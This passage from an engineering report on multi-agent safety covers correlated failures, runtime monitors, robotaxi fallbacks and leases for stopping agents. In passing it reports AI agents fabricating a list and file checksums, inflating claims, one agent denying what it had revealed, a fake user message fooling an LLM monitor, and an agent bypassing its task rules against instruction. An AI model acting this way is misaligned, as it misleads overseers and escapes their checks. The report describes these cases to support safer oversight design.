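All four agents in the Village, which by then also included Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet's version also included three venues, and o3 added some media outlets. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that a language model summarised,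 o3 also reported checksums (digital fingerprints) for files that were not there.

The agents also came to treat sign-ups for the event as lost. A staff member told them none had been lost and suggested that one agent had hallucinated the loss "and then you all recorded it to your memory". The agents eventually gave up on the list, and 23 people came to the event.

The way these agents store memories helps explain why the corrections had so little effect. An agent takes 40 actions, writes what seems important to a memory file, and condenses the file when it grows too long. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that conclusions survive this process while the doubts and reasons behind them can disappear. For example, "o3 mentioned a list, but I couldn't find it" might become "find the list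 of 93 contacts". A person's correction in the chat then conflicts with four memory files that all contain the same error.

Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day looking for another imaginary document, or possibly the same one, and interpreted a human correction as gaslighting. Their logs recorded the search but provided no evidence of whether the document existed.

Errors can also grow as agents repeat them. The Village agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and received a polite, probably automatic, rejection. They recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

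These cases show how a false claim can spread, but not how often this happens. The Village is not a controlled experiment, and invented claims that the agents quickly dropped would have attracted less attention.

### Why two checkers can be little better than one

Engineers often guard against mistakes with redundancy, which means adding a second component that can do the job if the first one fails. Suppose two programs look for the helicopter in each photograph, and each misses it in 1 photograph out of 100. If their misses are independent, both miss it in $0.01\times0.01$ of the photographs, or 1 in 10,000.

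But both programs will probably miss the helicopter if smoke hides it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". In the beta-factor model, a simple way of estimating their effect, a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from causes that defeat every component at once. If each program has a miss rate $p$ of 1% and a tenth of its misses have a shared cause, then

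$$P(\text{both miss})\approx\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2=0.001+0.009^2\approx0.00108,$$

or about 1 in 925. The table shows what happens with other values of $\beta$ and with a third program.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two programs both miss | Three programs all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |

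When shared causes account for 10% of each program's failures (a beta factor of 10%), adding a third program barely improves reliability. Reducing that share to 1% makes a pair of programs more than five times as reliable.

Programs can also miss the helicopter in the same photographs without sharing any fault, because some photographs are harder than others. Suppose each program misses the helicopter in 0.1% of clear photographs and 9.1% of smoky ones, and one photograph in ten is smoky. Each program then misses it in 1% of all photographs. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both programs miss the helicopter in about one photograph in 1,200, eight times as often as the simple calculation predicts.

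The nuclear industry has led work on common-cause failures since a 1975 reactor safety study, as Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta-factor method to software in digital control systems. For either use, the difficult part is finding a realistic value for $\beta$.

### The experiment with 27 programs

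In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a majority vote decides the output. The method would be very reliable if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

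Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests. They then ran all the programs on a million random cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 cases of two or more programs failing together, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalysed the data.

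About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot about 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved students from both universities, so the students could not simply have copied from their neighbours.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They called the programming process casual and the problem too small, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they fixed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

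In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that a NASA-led group, which included one of their critics, had tested 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion as they had. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent correlated failures.

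Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, but their data also show that voting can help even when programs don't fail independently. The average program failed in about 700 of the million cases, while majority votes among three programs failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed in about one.

### Diversity in aircraft and reactors

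Some early safety-critical systems compared two programs instead of voting among three. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the crew could still fly and land safely using backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

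Comparing two programs' outputs catches a mistake unless both make the same one, but the system needs a safe way to stop when they disagree. The fire service could use this check for the drones if they can hover or land when the two programs disagree about where the helicopter is.

Grosvenor and colleagues, citing recent nuclear research, report that the main common-cause concern in digital control systems is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that nuclear engineers still rely on different designs as the established defence. The same kind of fault can stop a whole fleet of vehicles. Grosvenor and colleagues also report that aviation guidance on learned components calls for an independently designed monitor, which the next section covers.

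A second system is more useful if it uses different evidence from the first. Two neural networks that process the same smoky photograph can both miss a helicopter, but a radio receiver can detect the helicopter's transponder through the smoke.

Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that two programs fail independently at the level of reliability required of critical systems on airliners. That standard is roughly one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

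### Language models that share mistakes

Companies train different language models on much of the same text, so the models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a comparison of 349 models, mostly on questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

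The 60% figure measures how often two models would appear to confirm each other when both are wrong. It is not a beta factor, because it does not measure how often both are wrong. If the drones' two checkers both gave wrong positions for the helicopter, comparing the positions would reveal a problem only if they differed.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, accurate models that give the right answer all appear to make the same error.

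When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct. A reviewer agent in the valley could likewise approve a bad route because it makes the same mistake as the agent that proposed it.

Programs written by language-model agents also tend to fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs that coding agents had written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

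Many of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and some calculated the circle through all three points. That circle can be enormous when the points are nearly in a line, even though a much smaller one would cover them. Different agents made this mistake in programs written in different languages.

Ron and colleagues still conclude that voting is useful, because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. That drop overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one program caused more than half of all the failures, and the other two programs in a group could easily outvote it. Without that program, the average before voting would have been about 173. When two programs in a group shared a fault, they could outvote the correct one, and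 the worst groups still failed 419 times.

### Discussion and false consensus

Agents can also become less independent by reading one another's answers. Suppose three agents each judge correctly whether a photograph shows the helicopter 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and they vote without seeing the other answers, the majority is right $0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2$ of the time, or 89.6%. If the second and third agents copy the first, the vote is unanimous but right only 80% of the time.

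Experiments on conformity in language models often follow those of the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose human participants in 1951 went along with a unanimous wrong group about 32% of the time. In the version described in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model sees seven earlier participants give the same wrong answer before it responds. According to *Silent Dissent* (2026), such experiments show that language models also conform to unanimous wrong majorities, and do so more when they are uncertain.

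*Silent Dissent* also examined activity inside four models. Agents that gave in to the majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. A unanimous vote can therefore hide information that would have shown up as disagreement if the agents had voted separately.

Debate can help when an agent contributes a fact or finds a real error, so not every changed answer shows conformity. But the gains are unreliable. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites one study in which weak models corrected only 3.6% of biased positions during debate. In another study, debate was not significantly more accurate than independent answers once researchers combined both sets of answers the same way.

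### Testing the remedies

Using different models makes majority voting more reliable, but less than it would be if the models failed independently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. After removing programs that failed basic tests, they simulated majority votes. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. This fell to 27% when all three came from the same model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

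No combination beat the best single model. The programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. This is a serious weakness for safety because backups often matter most in unusual conditions.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best agent in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Before adding weaker agents to a vote, the fire service should compare the group with its best agent working alone.

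Blind votes, in which agents answer before seeing one another's answers, prevent copying and add very little overhead. But the programs that Nogueira and colleagues tested still failed together even though they could not influence one another. Blind voting therefore does not prevent errors that come from shared training.

Checks against outside facts can catch errors that every model shares. Counting the rows in the Village's mailing list would have shown that it was empty, whatever the agents had written in their memories. But the evidence has to be separate. Kozobarich describes two agents that relied on the same possibly compromised sign of identity and treated their agreement as independent confirmation. The check also has to distinguish "no" from "unknown". If a radio receiver detects no helicopter, the valley may be empty, or a helicopter may be there with its transponder off.

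Provenance labels, which record where information came from, could show that several reports have the same origin. Drone A's entry would read "no aircraft detected, drone A's camera, 14:02, heavy smoke", and any plan based on that entry would link back to it. The reviewer agent could then see that its approval and the planning agent's plan both relied on a single photograph.

Ordinary software should attach these labels, because a language model can invent them, as o3 apparently did with its checksums. Even accurate records may not settle an argument among agents. In a Village game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed its role in the chat, then denied having done so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but the group began to doubt them after more denials. The agent that first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

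Labels also make it more practical to roll back the system to an earlier state. If the fire service finds that drone A's entry was wrong, software can follow the links, withdraw every plan that depends on it, and have the planning agent replace only those plans. The software also has to correct each agent's private memory, or an agent may write the false entry back into the record. But rollback cannot undo actions outside the software, and drone B may already be in the helicopter's path when the fire service corrects the map.

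## Runtime monitors, backup controllers and safe stopping

Drone B needs a runtime monitor and a fallback to stay out of the helicopter's path even when the map is wrong. A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked component that watches a running system and intervenes before the system crosses a safety limit. A fallback is the behaviour a system switches to when it can no longer rely on normal operation. For a drone, this might be hovering or landing.

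### A simple controller behind a complicated one

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets engineers use a controller they cannot prove safe. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A baseline controller does something simple enough for engineers to verify in advance, such as braking and hovering. A decision module checks the advanced controller's commands and, if they are unsafe, switches to the baseline controller while it can still prevent an accident.

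*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) bases the switch on a distinction between admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from that state onward.

Suppose a drone must stay out of the helicopter's airspace. It flies at 15 metres a second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 7.5 metres before it starts to brake and $15^2/(2\times5)=22.5$ metres while braking, or 30 metres in total. At 10 metres from the edge, the drone is still in an admissible state, but it can no longer stop in time. The decision module must therefore switch at least 30 metres from the edge. If it checks ten times a second, the drone can travel 1.5 metres between checks, so the module should switch at 31.5 metres.

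The module also needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. If it did this as soon as the drone slowed down, the advanced controller might accelerate the drone towards the edge again, and the two would keep alternating. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) warns that such switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable alone. It therefore requires a minimum time under the baseline controller, called a dwell time, before the advanced one resumes.

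Other designs adjust the advanced controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares the options. Filters that adjust commands can chatter (switch rapidly on and off). Designs that blend two controllers' commands are hard to certify, and calculating reachable states during operation takes a lot of computing. Simplex suits small computers better, but engineers still have to work out the recoverable states, and a cautious approximation will make the drone brake more often than it needs to.

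*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, and only if the baseline controller and decision module run correctly. If all three share a computer and it freezes, the drone loses its backup too. The paper proposes a small core of verified software that can restart the whole computer. At 15 metres a second, a one-second restart would add 15 metres to the stopping distance. Like any redundant checker, the monitor also needs to rely on different evidence from the component it checks.

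Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the backup, or baseline, controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that puts most of the verification effort into the baseline controller and the switch, and another that assumes nothing about the baseline controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. At each step, the baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands to follow the advanced controller's next command. Software checks whether the combined plan is safe. If it is, the system carries out the advanced command and stores the rest of the plan. If not, or if the check takes too long, the system follows the last plan that passed.

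A method by Mehmood and colleagues lets engineers use a powerful baseline controller that they could not verify in advance. In case studies, it coordinated several robots and prevented collisions among groups of simulated F-16 fighter jets, even though the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands. Engineers must still prove the checking software correct, and the system needs one safe plan before it starts.

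### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s in late 2014. It has the same parts as Simplex, except that the advanced controller is a human pilot. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and warns the pilot if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot does not respond, and they may be distracted or unconscious, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

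Flying a working aircraft into the ground had been the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. By mid-2019, the US military credited Auto GCAS with preventing seven crashes and saving eight pilots. The military began adding the system to the F-35 that July, seven years ahead of schedule. These saves are persuasive because an unconscious pilot in a dive is unlikely to recover unaided. The count does not measure how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to act, but it is better evidence than exists for most runtime monitors.

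Avoiding the ground also suits a simple monitor because the ground is mapped and doesn't move, and pulling up rarely endangers anyone else. Avoiding another drone is harder because it moves, it isn't on a map, and the evasive manoeuvre is more likely to endanger others.

### A condition that keeps the system safe

Control barrier functions give engineers a way to decide how close to a limit a system may go, and how fast. The engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is zero at the safety limit and positive on the safe side. Suppose the state changes according to $\dot{x}=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy

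$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\geq-\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the limit, $h$ may fall quickly, but at the limit the right side is zero, so $h$ cannot fall. If the system starts on the safe side and every command satisfies the condition, it stays there. A monitor can therefore change the advanced controller's command only as much as needed to meet the condition.

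For a drone approaching the helicopter's airspace, let $h$ be the distance to the edge in metres and let $\alpha(h)=0.2h$. The drone's speed towards the edge may then be at most $0.2h$ metres a second. This limit is 15 metres a second at 75 metres, 5 at 25 metres and 1 at 5 metres. It falls to zero at the edge, so the drone never crosses.

This works only if the drone can slow down fast enough. With $\alpha(h)=0.2h$, it needs to brake at up to 3 m/s², which is within its limit of 5 m/s². With $\alpha(h)=0.5h$, it could fly at 15 m/s until it was 30 metres away, but would then have to brake at 7.5 m/s². The guarantee would fail because no available command would satisfy the condition. For $h$ to be a valid control barrier function, every safe state must have at least one available command that satisfies the condition. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model and accurate measurements,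 so engineers must add margins for reaction time, gusts and position errors.

### Two drones that both brake

Drones A and B are now flying head-on at 15 metres a second each. Their monitors can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second, and the drones must stop at least 30 metres apart. Each needs 30 metres to stop, as before, so the monitors must act when the distance between the drones is

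$$2\left(15\times0.5+\frac{15^2}{2\times5}\right)+30=90\text{ metres}.$$

The drones that collided had detected each other at 120 metres, so monitors with this rule would have had one second to spare, and both drones would have stopped.

Suppose B does not brake. A starts to react when the two are 90 metres apart and stops 3.5 seconds later, after flying 30 metres. By then B has flown 52.5 metres and is 7.5 metres away. It hits A half a second later. Braking earlier would only have delayed the collision, because A would still be hovering in B's path.

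A could move sideways instead. With the same acceleration and delay, it would have to start about 130 metres away to stay 30 metres clear of B. This would work only if B held its course, because the drones could still collide if B sidestepped in the same direction. Braking also depends on B, since it is safe if B brakes too. Airliners depend on each other in a similar way, since TCAS is far less effective when only one crew follows its advisory.

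Engineers can write the dependence into an interface contract. A's contract would assume that any drone ahead brakes within half a second at 5 m/s² or more, and would guarantee that A does the same. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from such contracts, so engineers don't have to analyse every combination of states. Three drones with 1,000 possible states each have a billion combinations. The contract also shows that the 90-metre rule is unsuitable for the hobbyist's drone, since nobody has guaranteed that it will brake.

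### When monitors get in one another's way

One drone's escape manoeuvre can endanger another drone. Suppose drone C follows drone A at 15 metres a second, 20 metres behind and at the same height. A's monitor detects drone B and correctly brakes, but it has no information about C. If C's monitor reacts half a second later, C flies another 7.5 metres before slowing and stops only 12.5 metres behind A. To stop 30 metres behind, C would have had to follow 37.5 metres behind.

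*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* gives each agent its own baseline controller and decision module. The designers choose the local rules so that the whole group is safe if every agent follows them. C must therefore keep enough distance to avoid hitting A even under the strongest braking that A's baseline controller might use. The extra spacing reduces how many drones can work in the valley at once, as it does in air traffic control.

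Monitors on the same drone can also conflict. Suppose one monitor keeps the drone at least 30 metres above the ground and another keeps it at least 50 metres below the helicopter. With the helicopter at 100 metres, the drone can fly between 30 and 50 metres. But if the helicopter descends to 70 metres to drop water, no altitude satisfies both monitors, because the second now requires the drone to be at 20 metres or lower. If each monitor takes control whenever its limit is at risk, the drone could climb and descend repeatedly beneath the helicopter.

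A single component should therefore check both limits and choose a command that satisfies both. Moving sideways, out from under the helicopter, may be enough. If no command satisfies both, the component needs a ranking of the limits that people chose in advance. The minimum height above the ground mainly protects the drone, while the other limit protects the helicopter's crew, so the drone should break the height limit and land if the ground below is clear.

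Caution can also bring a group to a standstill. A and B have stopped 30 metres apart, and each drone's monitor blocks it from moving until the other has left. Computer scientists call this a deadlock. It is safe for a while, but both drones are using up their batteries.

A right-of-way rule can break a deadlock between two drones but create one among three. If three drones approach the same point from evenly spaced directions, each has another on its right, so under a rule to give way to the right, all three wait forever. Ranking the drones by serial number prevents this, because exactly one drone always has the highest number. That drone moves while the others hold still or back away. This fails if the highest-ranked drone has a fault or no clear route. Hovering drones have minutes to spare, so the planning agent can then propose a new route, which the monitors check.

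Choosing at random is also more useful here than just before the collision, because hovering drones have time for several failed attempts. The monitors must still block both drones when they try to move at the same time.

### Monitors for language-model agents

A monitor for a language-model agent usually checks the agent's tool calls, such as a request to change the map or send a route. Some monitors use another language model as the judge, and others use fixed rules. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes examples of each. GuardAgent uses a learned component to write checking code for another agent, while Progent checks each call against symbolic rules about tools and their inputs. MiniScope automatically works out a narrow set of permissions.

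A call can follow every permission and still be unsafe if it relies on outdated information, as when the helicopter moved after the operator had approved a route. Zabolotnii therefore proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, which sets out what evidence an agent needs before it may act. The table applies the contract's six mandatory checks, called gates, to a new route for drone B.

| Gate | What it checks for the route |
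|---|---|
| Bounds | The planning agent may send this route, or has the approval it needs |
| Context | The map and the helicopter's position are recent and traceable |
| Evidence | The records are complete and come from valid sources |
| Eligibility | This version of the planning agent may do this task here |
| Supervision | A qualified operator can review the route in time, if it needs review |
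| Resolution | No earlier failure affecting the route remains unresolved |

The agent can act only if every applicable gate passes. If a gate fails or gives no answer, the agent must do something else, such as retry a limited number of times, ask a person, wait or stop. An approval lapses if the route, the map or the rules change before the agent acts. If nobody is available to review the route, the agent cannot treat silence as approval.

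Zabolotnii criticises the alternative, a single risk score. One vendor's introductory example adds three weighted probabilities and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message with an 85% chance of asking for someone's password gets through if the other two risks are absent, because their low scores offset the high one and the total is only about 0.38.

Zabolotnii tested the idea on coding agents that proposed changes to files. Of 174 invented changes, 87 contained a planted fault and 87 were harmless. The correct response was to block 63 of the faulty changes and send the other 24 to a person. In the first run, the contract let through seven of those 24. After he improved the detectors, it let through none, but this was on the same cases that had exposed the gaps. It also refused two of the harmless changes. The vendor's score let through 80 faulty changes, but a score with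 better settings made exactly the same decisions as the contract.

When each detector either raises a warning or does not, a weighted score can act as a set of mandatory gates. If the threshold for refusing an action is no higher than the smallest weight, any single warning is enough to refuse it. The choice between gates and scores therefore matters less than whether a good result on one check can cancel a bad result on another.

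A harder test used 124 new cases, which a language model from another company wrote without seeing the gates. The contract let through 35 of the 79 planted faults. Zabolotnii attributed two of these to an error in the test and judged that the detectors were not meant to catch another 17. That left 16 missed faults out of 62, or 26%. The tuned score missed the same ones because no detector had raised a warning for it to combine.

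He also compared the contract with an ordinary system that kept similar records and applied the same policy. On 72 simulated attempts to act, both matched the labels of two language-model judges every time. The contract therefore has no demonstrated advantage over a careful conventional design. All these tests used invented cases from software development, so they do not measure how well such gates would protect aircraft.

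The missed faults illustrate why a distance is easier to enforce than a condition such as "do not weaken the safety tests". Engineers can define a distance exactly, measure it, estimate the error and calculate how quickly it could shrink. But a file change can weaken a test in many ways. Some of the changes the gates missed switched tests off through configuration settings or by renaming a group of tests. Nobody can calculate how close an agent is to weakening a test, so there is no equivalent of the 90-metre mark at which to step in.

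Wording can also mislead a language-model monitor. Zabolotnii cites a research system that paused any tool call with a risk score of 3 or more out of 10 until a person decided whether to allow it. When testers added a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and the score fell below 3 in 12 of 30 runs. Wording cannot mislead a monitor that measures the distance between two drones, although false position data could.

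Engineers can sometimes replace a vague condition with measurable ones. "Do not endanger the helicopter" could become a minimum distance from the helicopter, a maximum age for its position data, and a ban on editing the airspace map during a water drop. These rules are enforceable, but each covers only part of the original condition, so engineers have to use the hazard analysis to find the parts that no rule covers.

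### Robotaxis stop across Wuhan

Most of these monitors assume that the system can stop safely. On the evening of 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

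The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The official police statement gave no number. The officer said that the doors could open but that some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

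One passenger, Lu Guanggu, said in Wang (2026), *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer his repeated calls, and after about 30 minutes an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. Online videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars, but the police reported no injuries.

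Other passengers had different experiences with the emergency button. One told reporters that the system repeatedly cut off his calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. Another got through in about ten seconds, was told there was a network fault and left the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

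The police gave a preliminary cause of "system failure", which is too broad to explain much. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software, since so many stopped at once. A July column, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact, without naming a source, that lost communication triggered a "minimal-risk strategy" that stopped the cars where they were. This explanation fits the messages passengers received, but neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed it.

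Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April. The next day, the city's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish its findings. Three national agencies then told local governments to review their robotaxi operations, and regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed people cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

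The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that the national review ended in late June and some cities began issuing permits again. Residents saw Apollo Go cars on Wuhan's roads from early July, some with safety drivers, and by August passengers could book rides in a few outer districts. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

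China also approved a mandatory safety standard for automated driving on 30 July, which takes effect in July 2027. It specifies when a vehicle must start a minimal-risk strategy and how to carry it out, according to Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself. The June draft required a vehicle to use its own systems to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance, according to 数智研究社. Work on the standard began in 2025, so it was not simply a response to Wuhan.

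### A fallback for the whole fleet

If lost communication was the cause, each car may have followed its fallback correctly. Other drivers can pass one stopped car with flashing lights, but a hundred can block the roads that police and recovery crews need. Waymo's robotaxis had also stalled during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. When many vehicles share a network or a map, engineers have to judge the fallback by what happens when all the vehicles use it at once.

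The fallback should not depend on whatever has failed. Zhu argued that the cars should ideally have pulled over. A car that has lost its connection can do this only if it can find a safe place using its own sensors and stored map. Stopping at once makes sense if the brakes or sensors are failing, but a car that has lost only its connection could continue slowly to the next exit. The system therefore needs several fallbacks and a way to tell which parts still work.

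People and space can also run out. Suppose ten recovery crews each take 20 minutes to move a car. They can start on one car almost immediately, but moving 100 cars will take them 200 minutes. If all 100 passengers call a centre with ten staff and each call takes five minutes, the last callers will wait 45 minutes for an answer. A test with one car would not reveal either delay.

The drones in the valley have a similar problem. Suppose a radio failure makes all three return to the same landing pad. If they fly there at the same height, the fallback creates a risk of collision. Separate heights would prevent this, but the drones would still have to land one at a time. If each landing takes two minutes and every drone arrives with five minutes of battery left, the third runs out of power before it lands. The fire service could give each drone its own pad or make the drones turn back earlier.

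Hovering only postpones the decision, and landing immediately could put a drone in the fire or among the firefighters. The fire service should therefore choose a fallback for each part of each route and load it onto the drone before take-off. It should also stagger the restart, because if all three drones resumed their old routes as soon as the radio came back, they could fly into airspace that the helicopter had since entered.

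### Stopping agents after their supervisor has gone

Shutting down an orchestrator does not automatically stop the agents it directs. Suppose the operator shuts down the planning agent because it has begun to send strange routes. The drones still have their last routes, the mapping agent still has permission to control drone C, and the planning agent can no longer send them a stop command.

The operator's software could send a stop command directly to every agent, but it would need a current list of them, including any that the planning agent or its helpers created during the flight. Even with a complete list, the command could be lost if smoke blocks the radio.

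Permissions that expire, which also help with handoffs, are a better safeguard. Computer scientists have used them since the 1980s and call them leases. Suppose each lease lasts 30 seconds and the operator's system renews it every 10 seconds while the planning agent has approval to work. After a shutdown, the renewals stop and every lease runs out within 30 seconds. This limit holds only if no agent can give a helper a lease that ends later than its own. Otherwise, an agent could grant a new 30-second lease just before its own expired, and its helper could do the same, so a chain of three agents could keep working for 90 seconds.

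A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 450 metres in 30 seconds. A shorter lease would stop it sooner, but would also cause more unnecessary stops. If the radio loses 10% of renewals at random, the chance of losing three in a row during an hour's flight is about 28%. Smoke could make long gaps more common. The operator therefore still needs a direct stop command for emergencies, with the lease as a backup if the command does not arrive.

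When a lease expires, the drone should switch to its fallback. In the helicopter's airspace, the fallback should be to leave by the shortest clear route, because hovering there would be dangerous and cutting the motors would drop the drone on anyone below. The drone should also reject any command it receives after the sender's lease has expired, even if the sender issued the command before then.

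The drone has to check the lease itself, because an agent may find a way around checks in its own software. Zabolotnii cites an open-source system in which an agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. The system then saved the method for later tasks. If the drone's control interface accepts commands without a valid lease, an agent that reaches that interface can keep flying the drone after the operator has shut down its supervisor.

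## Proof, simulation and testing of the combined system

A lease protects the helicopter only if the drones enforce it in every situation, including those that never came up in test flights. Checking every state the whole system can be in would be the most thorough approach, but the number of states grows too quickly for this to be practical.

Suppose each agent has 20 modes, such as surveying, hovering or returning with a low battery. Two agents have 400 joint states, because each mode of one can occur with each mode of the other. Ten agents have

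$$20^{10}\approx1.02\times10^{13},$$

or about 10 trillion. A computer that checked a million states a second would need about four months. With an eleventh agent it would need six and a half years, and with a twelfth about 130 years. The fire service's three drones have only 8,000 joint states, but this count leaves out their positions, speeds and battery levels, which vary continuously.

### Three ways to prove a property

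A model checker is a program that explores the states a system can reach and tests them against a property, such as "no two drones ever share a height band". It can check some systems that have far too many states to list, because many combinations of agents' states are unreachable and the checker can often handle large groups of states together. If the property fails, the checker produces the steps that led to the failure, which engineers can replay.

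Engineers have to give the checker a model of the system, a precise property to check and a description of what the surroundings may do. If they model drone B as holding its course, the checker will report that drone A's avoidance rule is safe. If they model B as following the same rule and allow for smoke to the west, the checker will find the head-on collision within a few steps.

A theorem prover checks a mathematical argument line by line, and one proof can cover infinitely many positions and speeds. The argument usually depends on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step and rules out an accident. "The drone can still brake before the edge of the helicopter's airspace" can be an invariant if the monitor acts in time. "The drone is outside the airspace" is not one, because a drone one metre outside at full speed will soon be inside. Finding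 a suitable invariant has traditionally required specialists.

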